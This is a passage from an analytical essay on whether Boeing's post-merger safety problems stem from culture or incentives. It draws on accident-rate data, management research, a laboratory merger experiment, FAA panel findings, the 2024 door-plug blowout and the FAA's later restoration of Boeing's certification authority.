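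Anyone who says that McDonnell Douglas's culture spread to Boeing needs to specify which culture. The 1967 merger of McDonnell and Douglas is a better precedent for a change in structure than for a change in culture. Managers in St. Louis controlled the money that Douglas needed for new airliners, and they could withhold it without changing what Douglas's engineers believed.

### Airbus and the accident rates

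Airbus sold to the same airlines as Boeing and was first to put new engines on its small airliner. Accident rates allow a rough comparison of Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. The figures below cover accidents through 2025 and come from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economical repair. Departures are estimated by dividing the number of hull losses by the published rate.

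| Aircraft | Manufacturer | Hull losses | Departures, millions | Losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-9 | McDonnell Douglas | 91 | 63 | 1.45 |
| 737-100/-200 | Boeing | 103 | 59 | 1.76 |
| MD-80/-90 | McDonnell Douglas | 37 | 47 | 0.78 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | Boeing | 68 | 77 | 0.88 |
| DC-10 | McDonnell Douglas | 28 | 9 | 2.98 |
| A300 | Airbus | 17 | 6 | 2.69 |
| MD-11 | McDonnell Douglas | 11 | 3 | 3.41 |
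| 747-400 | Boeing | 11 | 9 | 1.17 |
| A320 family, older engines | Airbus | 32 | 190 | 0.17 |
| 737 Next Generation | Boeing | 23 | 140 | 0.16 |
| A320neo family | Airbus | 1 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | 2 | 7.4 | 0.27 |

McDonnell Douglas's airliners were not generally more dangerous than Boeing's. Its small jets had slightly lower loss rates than the 737s of the same generation. The MD-11's loss rate was almost three times that of the 747-400, which fits the company's poor reputation, although airlines used the two aircraft differently. The rates also include accidents that had little to do with design. In 2025, for example, Boeing counted an Airbus that burned while parked and a regional jet that collided with an Army helicopter.

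The 737 MAX has lost aircraft at nearly seven times the rate of the A320neo, but two losses are too few for a reliable rate. If losses occur independently at a steady rate, and the expected number is λ, then the chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

At the A320neo's rate, 7.4 million departures would produce 0.3 expected losses, with about a 4 percent chance of two or more. At the 737 Next Generation's rate, they would produce 1.2, with about a 34 percent chance of two or more. Two losses alone therefore can't show that the 737 MAX was more dangerous than the model it replaced. The evidence against it comes from the investigations, which found that the same software pushed the nose down in both crashes.

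The published rate also understates the danger of the original design. Both crashes happened before regulators grounded the aircraft, and airlines made most of the 7.4 million departures after Boeing had changed MCAS. The rate fell from 0.41 to 0.27 in 2025 because airlines made more flights without losing an aircraft.

The 787 complicates the argument that Boeing's new priorities made its aircraft unsafe in general. Critics attacked the 787's outsourcing more than that of any other Boeing aircraft, but Boeing's table lists no hull losses for the model. The table leaves out Air India flight 171, a 787 that crashed in June 2025, because an international group had classified the accident's cause as unknown or undetermined.

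Fitting new engines was easier for Airbus than for Boeing because the A320 was 20 years newer than the 737 and sat higher off the ground, which left more room under the wing. Airbus also moved first, so it did not have to match a rival's delivery dates with an older airframe. Its success shows that competition for the same customers does not by itself lead a manufacturer to build something like MCAS. An explanation based on market pressure also has to include the fact that Boeing was the follower and had the less adaptable aircraft. Airbus might have made similar compromises in that position, but comparing the two companies cannot settle whether it would have.

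### Managers from General Electric

Some journalists trace the change in Boeing's culture to General Electric and Jack Welch, its chief executive from 1981 to 2001, whom many American managers admired for his focus on profit and cost. Bryan Corliss, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2020), says Boeing adopted Welch's model after the merger. Dominic Gates, in The Columbian's *Boeing's long fall and how it might recover*, says Boeing's leaders imitated Welch from the early 2000s, demanding price cuts from suppliers every year and moving work away from the unionized plants around Seattle.

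Like Stonecipher and McNerney, David Calhoun had a long career at General Electric, where he spent 26 years. He became Boeing's chief executive in January 2020, after the crashes, but had been a director since 2009.

This explanation accounts for McNerney better than the merger does, since he never worked at McDonnell Douglas. According to Fortune (2024), he rejected "Every 25 years a big moonshot" as a way to run the business. The two explanations overlap completely for Stonecipher, because he brought whatever he had learned at General Electric to Boeing through the merger. The board that chose McNerney also included directors from McDonnell Douglas.

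A General Electric background does not necessarily mean neglect of safety, since Stonecipher's old division there made aircraft engines, which also have to meet strict safety rules. Boeing also could have adopted Welch's ideas without General Electric alumni. Condit, a Boeing veteran, announced the 1998 shareholder goals and had urged Stonecipher to stay after the merger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some Hail, Some Fear Return of Boeing Ex-Exec*.

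Critics often say Boeing should have chosen Alan Mulally, an engineer who had worked on the 777, as chief executive in 2005 instead of McNerney. Mulally might have launched a new small airliner sooner. But he did not oppose financial management, and told his staff at weekly reviews of cost and inventory that "The data will set you free."

### Writers who dispute the merger account

The consultant Scott Hamilton challenges the conventional account most directly in his book *The Rise and Fall of Boeing*. According to his firm, Leeham, he argues that this account has the order wrong because Boeing introduced "shareholder value" before the merger. Hamilton calls the original 777 the last hurrah of the old Boeing.

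Boeing's pay records support part of his case. The company was already granting stock options to thousands of employees in 1996, and Shrontz's cost cutting was well under way. If Boeing had been moving in this direction for years, McDonnell Douglas's managers may have joined a company whose management already agreed with them.

Supporters of the merger account can reply that shareholder value became a rule for ordinary managers only after the merger. A former employee recalls in The Lean Thinker's *Boeing* (2024) that in early 1999 Boeing sent everyone with a management job code to a class. The instructors said that shareholder value would now be the main consideration in decisions and taught RONA as the measure to use. This first-hand account supports the critics' claim about RONA, although the writer was remembering the class 25 years later and no longer had the handouts. The writer remembers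 the reforms before the merger as efforts to improve quality.

Cranky Flier also argues that Boeing's problems predate the merger, but gives the outsourcing of the 787 as an example. Readers pointed out that Boeing launched the 787 years after the merger. The cost cuts of 1995 would have been a better example. The post accepts that McDonnell Douglas's outlook made things worse, so it mainly disputes how much the merger mattered.

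Crosscut's *Coming to grips with a changed old friend* (2009) takes the opposing view: "The merger with McDonnell Douglas is what happened." It contrasts the 747, which took about 29 months from the start of design to flight, with the long-delayed 787. The comparison is too favorable to the old Boeing, because the 747 almost bankrupted the company.

In *Boeing and a dramatic change of direction*, the economist John Kay (2003) writes that a director put his head on the table when he realized that Boeing's managers did not know what return the 747 would earn. Kay contrasts this approach with Condit's talk of a "value-based environment" after the merger. His column appeared in December 2003, so the 737 MAX could not have influenced it. But he says the 747 gamble succeeded partly because the aircraft had little competition for two decades, an advantage that Airbus had since taken away.

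### What the comparisons can separate

Airline deregulation helps explain why every manufacturer had to care more about cost. It came too early to explain a change around 1997 on its own, and it affected Airbus's customers too. The shareholder-value movement fits the timing better, but it influenced Boeing before the merger as well as through it.

The FAA widened its delegation to manufacturers in 2005, after it had certified the 737 Next Generation and before it certified the 737 MAX. This may have made it easier for Boeing to keep information about MCAS from the agency. But the FAA already had a habit of deferring to manufacturers. After the Windsor accident in 1972, it settled for what Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* calls "a gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas.

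| Comparison | Reading it helps most | What still confuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's cost cutting before and after August 1997 | Market-pressure, since the cuts began first | Cheaper production is not the same as less careful design |
| 737 Next Generation and 737 MAX | None in particular | The merger, new targets, new leaders and the ODA all came between them |
| McDonnell Douglas's military and airliner businesses | Incentives, since control of investment mattered more than shared beliefs | Douglas may have declined under any owner |
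| A320neo and 737 MAX | Counts against a simple market-pressure reading | Airbus had a newer airframe and moved first |
| Stonecipher and McNerney | Counts against a culture that came only from McDonnell Douglas | Directors from McDonnell Douglas helped choose McNerney |

Comparing Boeing's own divisions after 1997 would be more useful. If the culture-transfer reading is right, the military business, run by former McDonnell Douglas managers, should have changed first. Most of the known evidence comes from the airliner business, where cost cutting began before those managers arrived and Boeing veterans, first Woodard and then Mulally, remained in charge. This evidence fits the culture-transfer reading poorly, but a proper test would need records of how engineers in both divisions worked before and after the merger.

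The merger is most useful for explaining who had the power to change Boeing after its production broke down. It made Stonecipher second in command two months before the breakdown. He had a large personal stake in the share price and few ties to the managers he wanted to replace. Without the merger, Boeing would still have faced Airbus, impatient investors and an outdated production system, but Condit would have had to find someone else to impose a remedy, and that person might have chosen a different one.

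## Studies of other firms and laboratory experiments on merged groups

Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas is a single case, so no one can observe what would have happened after 1997 under other managers or targets. Researchers can compare hundreds of companies to see whether financial pressure and harm usually occur together. Experimenters can also merge two groups in a laboratory without changing how they pay anyone, which separates the effects of culture from those of incentives as Boeing's history does not.

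### Injuries at companies close to their earnings forecasts

Stock analysts forecast the quarterly earnings per share of large American companies, and investors may punish a company that falls slightly short. When eBay missed the forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one cent, its share price fell 22 percent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Managers at many of the companies that match or barely beat a forecast therefore probably strained to reach it.

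Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) compared injuries at companies that matched or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts with injuries at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The study used more than 35,000 yearly records from individual factories, distribution centers and other sites belonging to 868 companies, covering 2002 to 2011. The median site reported 4.24 injuries per 100 employees if its company had matched the forecast or beaten it by up to two cents, and 3.69 otherwise, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other differences between companies, Caskey and Ozel estimated that injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher under the most earnings pressure.

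Injuries were higher where employees produced more and where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of rewards for measured tasks would predict. But a 10 percent rise in production per employee went with only about 1 percent more injuries. Caskey and Ozel could not measure safety spending directly, because companies report it as part of general overhead. And a rush of orders might lead a company both to overwork its staff and to meet its forecast, even if its managers were not trying to meet it.

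The link was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. Boeing had strong unions and large government contracts, so its workers were probably better protected than most. These protections do much less for passengers. When an engineer skips a failure analysis, the company's premiums for worker injury insurance do not rise, and a union that bargains over workloads may never hear about it.

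Injury rates are a poor proxy for design quality. A design flaw can stay hidden much longer than an injury, which appears in that year's records, so design work may be more vulnerable to financial pressure. But engineers develop an airliner over several years, so the pressure of a single quarter should matter less to them than to a factory rushing to ship goods by the end of the month. Caskey and Ozel's results make it more believable that financial targets reduced care at Boeing, but they don't show by how much.

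UCLA Anderson Review describes two later studies that bear on Boeing's structure. In one, workplaces that managers could easily reach from headquarters usually had fewer violations, but the pattern reversed when managers were under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. If that applies to Boeing, moving headquarters from Seattle to Chicago could have done harm or good, depending on what top managers wanted from the factories. In the other, workers filed more safety complaints where unemployment benefits were higher, presumably because losing a job would cost them less. This suggests that fear of retaliation can keep people quiet whatever their colleagues believe about safety.

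### Injuries after a change of owner

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workplace injuries fell after private-equity firms bought companies. These firms usually buy with a lot of borrowed money and aim to resell at a profit, so the finding is evidence against the idea that finance-minded owners generally make workplaces more dangerous.

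One study examined buyouts of American companies listed on the stock market between 1997 and 2007. It matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry and compared injuries in the four years before and after the buyout. Relative to the matched workplaces, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11 to 15 percent. That meant three or four fewer injuries a year at an average workplace, which had 448 employees. The improvement appeared in the second year, which is more consistent with a change in how people worked than with a sudden change in the accounts.

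Government inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer violations after buyouts, and the chance that they would find a serious one fell by 22 to 29 percent. This suggests that the drop in recorded injuries was not just a result of new owners recording fewer of them. Employment fell more at the safer workplaces, so the owners did not reduce injuries mainly by eliminating dangerous jobs.

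Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more data and monitored operations, sometimes including safety, more closely. Boeing's managers also tracked costs, overtime and defects on a weekly spreadsheet after the merger, so close financial monitoring is not enough to explain a decline in safety. Whether the monitoring covers safety and what happens to managers with bad figures may matter more.

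After buyouts of publicly traded companies, injuries fell more at those that many analysts had followed and whose large shareholders had traded often. Buyouts of companies that were already private brought no clear improvement. These patterns suggest that leaving the stock market relieved some pressure for quick results. One former private-equity executive said owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years. Cohn and colleagues call the explanation based on market pressure speculative, because these companies may differ in other ways.

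Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety worsened when coal mines passed from private owners to publicly traded companies, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was also concentrated in communities where the previous owner had stronger local ties.

Together, the two studies fit the market-pressure and incentives explanations better than the claim that financial managers are dangerous in themselves. But they do not explain a change at Boeing in 1997, because both Boeing and McDonnell Douglas were already publicly traded. The buyout results may also be too optimistic when applied to an airliner maker. An owner who plans to sell within a few years has good reason to reduce injuries, which a buyer can check, but less reason to look for a design flaw that may only emerge under the next owner.

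### Stock options and product recalls

Product recalls are more comparable to the 737 MAX case than workplace injuries are, because they involve danger to customers. In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) examined whether recalls are more common when a chief executive is paid largely in stock options. An option gains value if the share price rises but costs its holder nothing if the price falls, so it may encourage an executive to take risks.

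*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study by Wowak and colleagues of 386 chief executives of companies that make food, drinks, personal care products, drugs and medical devices. Using data from 2004 to 2011, they measured the share of pay that came from options over two years and counted recalls in the following year. They included recalls of products that could cause serious harm or death and of those that could cause temporary or reversible harm. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls.

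*Strategic CSR* (Chandler, 2016) quotes The Wall Street Journal as reporting that raising options from 25 to 75 percent of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35 percent. A company with a 10 percent chance of a recall in a given year would then have a 13.5 percent chance, so most companies with generous options would still have no recall that year. The order of events makes it less likely that recalls led to the options, but a board that wants fast growth might both grant options and press managers to launch products quickly.

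The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives and almost absent for founders. Wowak and colleagues think that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. This difference is some of the best evidence that people respond differently to the same incentive depending on what they value.

But companies may also differ in how willing they are to issue recalls. *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), Indiana University's summary of research by Kevin Mayo and colleagues, describes a similar pattern in another industry. New chief executives may find it easier to announce a recall because they can blame their predecessors, while veterans may leave some problems unannounced. If so, fewer recalls under a veteran do not necessarily mean safer products. Mayo and colleagues recommend a permanent board committee on product quality,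 which few of the consumer companies they reviewed had. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety until after the crashes.

According to Gilroy, options fell from about half of chief executives' pay in the early 2000s to perhaps 15 or 20 percent by 2015. The result is therefore more relevant to Boeing just after the merger, when Stonecipher held options on more than a million shares, than to the years when it developed the 737 MAX. The study's time horizon was also only one year. Contaminated food would usually be discovered in that time, but the first 737 MAX crash came seven years after the launch.

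Crashes are also too rare to study with the same method. Suppose that a manufacturer's design choices cause a fatal crash once every 20 years on average. If generous stock options raised that risk by 35 percent, there would be one about every 15 years, and nobody could detect the difference in a single company's history. Researchers can detect such effects on recalls because many companies have recalls. The 35 percent figure assumes that options affect crashes in the same proportion as recalls, which is a guess.

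### The backgrounds of chief executives

Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues found in *Leading safely* (2025) that companies had fewer workplace injuries under generalists, meaning chief executives with broad, transferable management skills. The difference was larger where competition was intense or money was short. These chief executives gave employees lighter workloads and made more prudent hiring decisions. This finding on injuries differs from the popular account of Boeing, in which executives who built their careers on general management neglect safety. One of the paper's examples is David Cote, who had worked at General Electric before he ran Honeywell from 2002 to 2017. Stonecipher and McNerney had also come from General Electric, so that background alone does not predict a poor safety record.

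A chief executive's outlook does seem to matter in other ways. Claims Journal's *CEOs Who Experience Natural Disasters Are More Likely to Lead Safer Workplaces* (2026) describes a study of more than 500 chief executives of American companies from 2002 to 2011. The researchers identified where each had lived between the ages of 5 and 15 and how much damage natural disasters had done there. The article reports that companies whose chief executives came from the worst-hit tenth had about 24 percent fewer injuries than comparable companies.

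A childhood flood happened decades before any bonus plan, so pay cannot have caused the difference in outlook. The study is therefore useful evidence for one part of the culture-transfer reading, that leaders bring their values with them. The result could still reflect whom boards choose, since a board that already cares about safety may prefer a certain kind of candidate.

The effect was strongest where chief executives had more power over their boards, faced intense pressure to meet earnings targets, or worked in industries with weaker unions. A leader's character therefore seems to matter most when the pressure to cut corners is high and few others can resist it. But none of these researchers compared executives trained in finance with engineers or counted faults in product design, so their work does not directly support the claim that an engineer in charge would have built a safer 737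 MAX.

### An experiment with merged groups

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer created two-person "firms" from students at Carnegie Mellon University and the California Institute of Technology. Both members looked at the same 16 photographs of offices. The experimenter showed the "manager" eight of them in order, and the manager had to describe them so that the "employee" could pick out the same eight in the same order. The two swapped roles each round.

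Both earned more if they finished sooner. For a round that took T seconds, rounded to the nearest ten, each received

1 − T / 300 dollars

At first the pairs needed long descriptions of the photographs, but each pair developed a shorthand that worked very well for them and meant little to anyone else. One pair began by describing three people, their clothes, their hair and the charts on their computers, and after several rounds said only "PowerPoint." Other pairs called the same photograph "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling."

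After 20 rounds, Weber and Camerer merged two firms, choosing at random which would acquire the other. A member of the acquiring firm became the permanent manager of two employees, their former partner and someone from the acquired firm. The merged firm then played ten more rounds. The table gives average times across the 11 sessions and the pay for a round completed in that time, ignoring rounding.

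| Stage | Average time | Pay for each round |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 249 seconds | $0.17 |
| Last round before the merger | 48 seconds | $0.84 |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds | $0.57 |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 seconds | $0.63 |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 seconds | $0.80 |

Every merged firm was slower in its first five rounds than the original firms had been in their last five. The old partner slowed down too, because the manager had to stop and explain things to the newcomer. Five control groups that had three members from the start were about as fast as the pairs, so having a third person did not cause the slowdown. Extra sessions in which one person was manager throughout gave the same results.

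The pay formula did not change, and everyone still earned more by finishing quickly, so a change in incentives cannot explain the fall in performance. The merged firms lost time because their members no longer shared a shorthand. Weber and Camerer showed that a difference in culture, in this very simple sense, can harm a merged firm even when pay stays the same and everyone wants the same result.

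The experiment is much weaker support for the culture-transfer reading of Boeing. The students' shorthand didn't involve any judgment about how much danger is acceptable. "Coffee mugs" and "cupboard in back" were equally good names for one photograph, and confusion only wasted time. An engineer who insists on two sensors and a manager who thinks one is enough may understand each other perfectly and still disagree about the risk. The merged firms had also nearly recovered after ten rounds, whereas in the popular account of Boeing the effect lasted almost two decades. And the experimenters decided who would be manager, so the experiment can't show how an acquired company's outlook could come to dominate its buyer.

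Weber and Camerer mention related experiments that may be closer to what happened with MCAS. Players invented a shared code from symbols, and it worked well until the sender had a reason to hide something from the receiver. Boeing's employees likewise had a commercial reason to play down MCAS to the FAA, so a clash of cultures is not needed to explain why they did.

Before the merger, the students also predicted how fast the merged firm would be. They had seen both firms' times, and whoever was left out of the merged firm could win up to $10 for an accurate guess. On average they predicted 69 seconds over the ten rounds, but the merged firms took 86. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic. Executives planning a merger may make the same mistake, since factories and aircraft orders are easier to count than habits.

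When the merged firms struggled, their members tended to blame each other. On a nine-point scale of competence, acquired employees gave their old partners an average of 6.7 and their new managers 4.8. Members of the acquiring firm also rated the newcomer lower than their old partner, although they recognized that the newcomer had the harder task. With so few sessions, some of these differences could have been due to chance.

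This tendency is a reason to be cautious about what Boeing's engineers said of the managers from McDonnell Douglas. People on each side of a difficult merger may come to see the other side as incompetent or ruthless even if neither is. Weber and Camerer mention a joke told at Chrysler after it merged with the German carmaker Daimler-Benz, that the "Chrysler" in DaimlerChrysler is silent. That joke and the one in Seattle about who had really bought whom are poor evidence of whose priorities prevailed.

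Weber and Camerer suggested replacing the original members one by one to see whether a group's culture survives once everyone who created it has left. Such an experiment would be a better model of the 737 MAX program, which began after fourteen years of retirements and hiring at the merged company.

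## What happened when Boeing changed its structure after the crashes

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed whom its engineers reported to, who oversaw safety and, to a lesser extent, the criteria for executive bonuses. The years since 2019 are therefore a rough test of whether changing a company's structure changes its culture. There is no comparison group, because Boeing applied the reforms across the company. The pandemic, a criminal case and a new safety law also affected employees during those years.

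### The reforms of 2019 to 2022

From April to August 2019, a temporary committee of Boeing's directors reviewed how the company designed and developed aircraft. The board adopted the committee's recommendations, and other reforms followed. The dates below come from the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in February 2024.

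| Year | Reform | Mainly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | All engineers report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive | Structure |
| 2019 | The board sets up a permanent aerospace safety committee | Structure |
| 2019 | Employees can report concerns confidentially through an online portal, Speak Up | Structure |
| 2019 | Directors who set executive pay must consult the safety committee | Incentives |
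| 2020 | The board can take back bonuses from executives over serious safety violations, including negligent supervision | Incentives |
| 2020 | The FAA accepts the airliner division's safety management system | Structure |
| 2021 | A chief aerospace safety officer takes charge of safety programs, under the chief engineer | Structure |
| 2021 | Boeing separates the administration of its ODA from the design engineers and business units | Structure |
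| 2022 | An ombudsperson begins advising ODA unit members who have concerns about their work | Structure |

Boeing moved its engineers under the chief engineer, which is close to what Andrew Hopkins recommends. He expects a change in structure to change behavior quickly, so under his theory the results should have been visible well before 2024.

A safety management system is a set of routine procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, reducing them, and checking that the remedy worked. The international standard has four parts: policy and objectives, risk management, assurance, and promotion. If a mechanic reports that colleagues keep removing a part without recording it, someone should estimate the danger and change the procedure (risk management), track whether unrecorded removals fall (assurance), and teach other teams about the problem (promotion).

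Boeing had been slow to adopt such a system. In 2009 it told the FAA that it supported the idea but expected only "small" benefits to its own safety and compliance, because its existing processes were mature. In a 2015 settlement with the agency, it pledged to put a system in place, and it was still developing a company-wide one after the crashes.

Boeing changed incentives much less than structure. In 2022, product safety made up a third of an operational score that counted for 15 percent of executives' company performance score. Boeing paid out 116 percent of the target that year, and product safety contributed about 5 of those 116 points, or about $43,000 of a $1 million bonus. Boeing gave safety and quality more weight in the airliner division's bonuses in 2024, but for the first five years after the crashes its executives had little financial reason to put safety ahead of delivery.

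In December 2020, Congress also passed a law that extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and required the FAA itself to approve each ODA unit member. A year later, the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff, stated that the FAA's Boeing office had found continuing undue pressure and was investigating it. That office had only 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers acting for the FAA. The reforms of 2019 and 2020 had therefore not ended the pressure by late 2021, although Boeing had only just begun to separate the ODA from the rest of the company.

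### What the expert panel found

The 2020 law also ordered the expert review, and the panel began work in March 2023. Its members included safety specialists from NASA and the FAA. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analyzed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. They also held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

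The FAA expert panel's 2024 report concluded that separating the ODA unit had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with its members or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom Boeing temporarily lays off. A member's ordinary company supervisor, who controlled the member's pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of the member's work for the FAA. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't requested.

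Some of the new structure existed mainly "on paper," in the panel's words. The written procedures the panel reviewed still described the old organization. Some engineers in the ODA unit still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones, so the effect of a new reporting line on their behavior was still untested.

The panel also saw a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Managers had introduced many programs, but many employees did not know what the programs were for. Employees doubted that Speak Up kept their names secret and preferred to take concerns to their own managers, in line with the surveys, where they trusted direct managers more than senior ones. A good manager may also fix a problem faster than the portal would. But the managers did not consistently enter these concerns into the safety management system,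 so the company could miss a problem that occurred in several places. A manager could also end up investigating a report about their own part of the company, which made some employees hesitate to file one.

Part of this criticism is weaker than it sounds. The panel found that most employees it interviewed lacked a good grasp of terms such as "just culture," which means a company does not punish honest mistakes. A mechanic can report a cracked bracket without knowing the term. The panel accepted that employees could do their part without the vocabulary, but still treated unfamiliarity with the programs as a failing.

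Employees may also have understated their fear of retaliation in interviews. Some mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, and some panel members thought that employees saw the review as an audit. Both would tend to make people guarded. The panel did not count how many interviewees held each view, so a reader can't tell how common each complaint was.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well the ODA reforms were working, but Boeing did not supply any. The panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the reforms' effects. Boeing tracked safety training by counting how many people completed it rather than testing what they had learned. Such counts can rise without anyone becoming more careful, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis would suggest.

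The panel's account of human factors, the study of how people use machines, is better evidence that structure matters. Specialists in this field study questions such as how quickly a crew will recognize a fault, which Boeing misjudged with MCAS. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767 around 1980, its specialists worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area, and the panel called the result the gold standard. Their influence later declined, which the panel attributed to reorganization, decentralization, downsizing and the relocation of headquarters. The panel did not date the decline or list the merger among its causes. Boeing was rebuilding the discipline by 2024.

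Part of the problem was at the FAA. FAA employees told the FAA panel that their managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. A unit member who expects to be overruled has less reason to risk an argument, however well Boeing protects them.

### The engineers' union's complaint

On April 18, 2024, two months after the panel finished, the engineers' union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law (SPEEA, 2024). The union accused Boeing managers of retaliating against two engineers who were also ODA unit members, the kind of case the panel had warned about.

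In 2022, two Boeing engineers insisted that the company redo an analysis of the onboard computer networks on the 777 and 787, using different assumptions, to comply with new FAA guidance. Managers objected that the work would cost money and delay production. After nearly six months of argument, Boeing redid the analysis because the FAA supported the engineers. Both engineers then received identical negative performance reviews, which Boeing uses in deciding raises, promotions and layoffs. According to the union, their manager admitted that he had rated them poorly because managers on the 777 and 787 programs had asked him to.

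One engineer left the company. The other filed a complaint through Speak Up, which required Boeing to send a report to the FAA. According to the union, Boeing replied that the case met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation, and closed it. Boeing also refused to give the union the report, so the union went to the labor board to get it.

The union had an interest in presenting a strong case, and the only account of Boeing's reply comes from the union. The legal definition of retaliation can also be narrower than the everyday meaning, so both sides could be right about the facts. But the alleged sequence of events is specific enough to check against performance reviews and emails, unlike a general complaint about culture.

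If the union's account is accurate, the ODA worked in that the engineers made Boeing redo the analysis, which is what Congress wants from unit members, but it failed to protect their careers afterward. Their colleagues may have learned that they could win such an argument, but more likely that it was not worth starting one. Boeing had separated the ODA from the business units the year before, yet managers in those units could apparently still influence a unit member's review.

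### The door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, while the expert panel was still at work, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet, about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines need an extra emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely with all 177 people on board.

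The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton. On September 18, 2023, workers opened the plug to repair nearby rivets without creating the required record. Someone closed it the next day, when none of the technicians assigned to that task were working. Because there was no record, no inspector checked the plug. Four bolts that should have held it in place were missing, and it crept upward over many flights until it came off.

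Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators never learned who had closed the door plug, and that they said even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident. The case resembles Rasmussen's account of how protections fail. Boeing had a procedure, specialist technicians and an inspection, but the inspection depended on a record of the work. When nobody made that record, the inspection was skipped and nothing showed that it was missing.

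The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems with how workers documented the removal of parts. The board concluded that in the two years before the accident, Boeing's safety management system was inadequate and did not find and reduce risks in advance. The FAA had accepted that system in 2020. It had confirmed that the system's design met the standard, which is easier to establish than whether the system worked in a factory.

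The accident resulted from factory work, so it is weak evidence on whether moving engineers under the chief engineer made design safer. It is much stronger evidence against the safety management system, which is supposed to find hazards such as workers repeatedly failing to create a record. Ed Pierson had warned about quality in the same factory in 2018, so the problems there may have continued after both the crashes and the first reforms.

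The accident is also hard to classify as a failure of culture. Workers might have skipped the record because everyone did, because they were in a hurry, or because they did not understand a complicated procedure. The NTSB's probable cause mostly supports the last explanation, but investigators could not ask the person who closed the plug. At the board's June 2025 meeting, NTSB officials acknowledged that Boeing and the FAA had improved their training and processes since the accident, but said both still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025).

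### Ortberg and the return of the FAA's trust

Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, became chief executive in August 2024 and chose to work in the Seattle area, near the airliner engineers. Tully (2026), in *Como o novo CEO da Boeing tirou empresa da crise de acidentes*, credits him with bringing operating discipline, a focus on engineering and cultural change. Ortberg expressed similar confidence in Aviation Week's *Why Boeing’s CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'*, an interview about the company's financial and cultural recovery. A chief executive's opinion of his own turnaround is weak evidence, but the FAA's decisions are a partly independent check.

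After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 737 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Once a factory reaches its limit, it gains nothing by hurrying to finish another aircraft, so workers have more time to do the job properly. Any improvement in quality under the limit might therefore fade as the FAA raises it.

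The FAA also restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. Every new aircraft needs one to confirm that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA said that over eight months the two had made comparable findings about production quality, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models again.

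Boeing and FAA inspectors worked in alternating weeks, so both groups checked similar aircraft from the same factories in the same months. This made the arrangement a better experiment than most of what Boeing has tried since 2019. However, Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them with its own, so they may have been more careful than they would be later. The comparison also tested the inspectors rather than the factory, since both groups could miss the same fault. The FAA was issuing every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft in 2023, and the agency's final checks did not catch the missing bolts.

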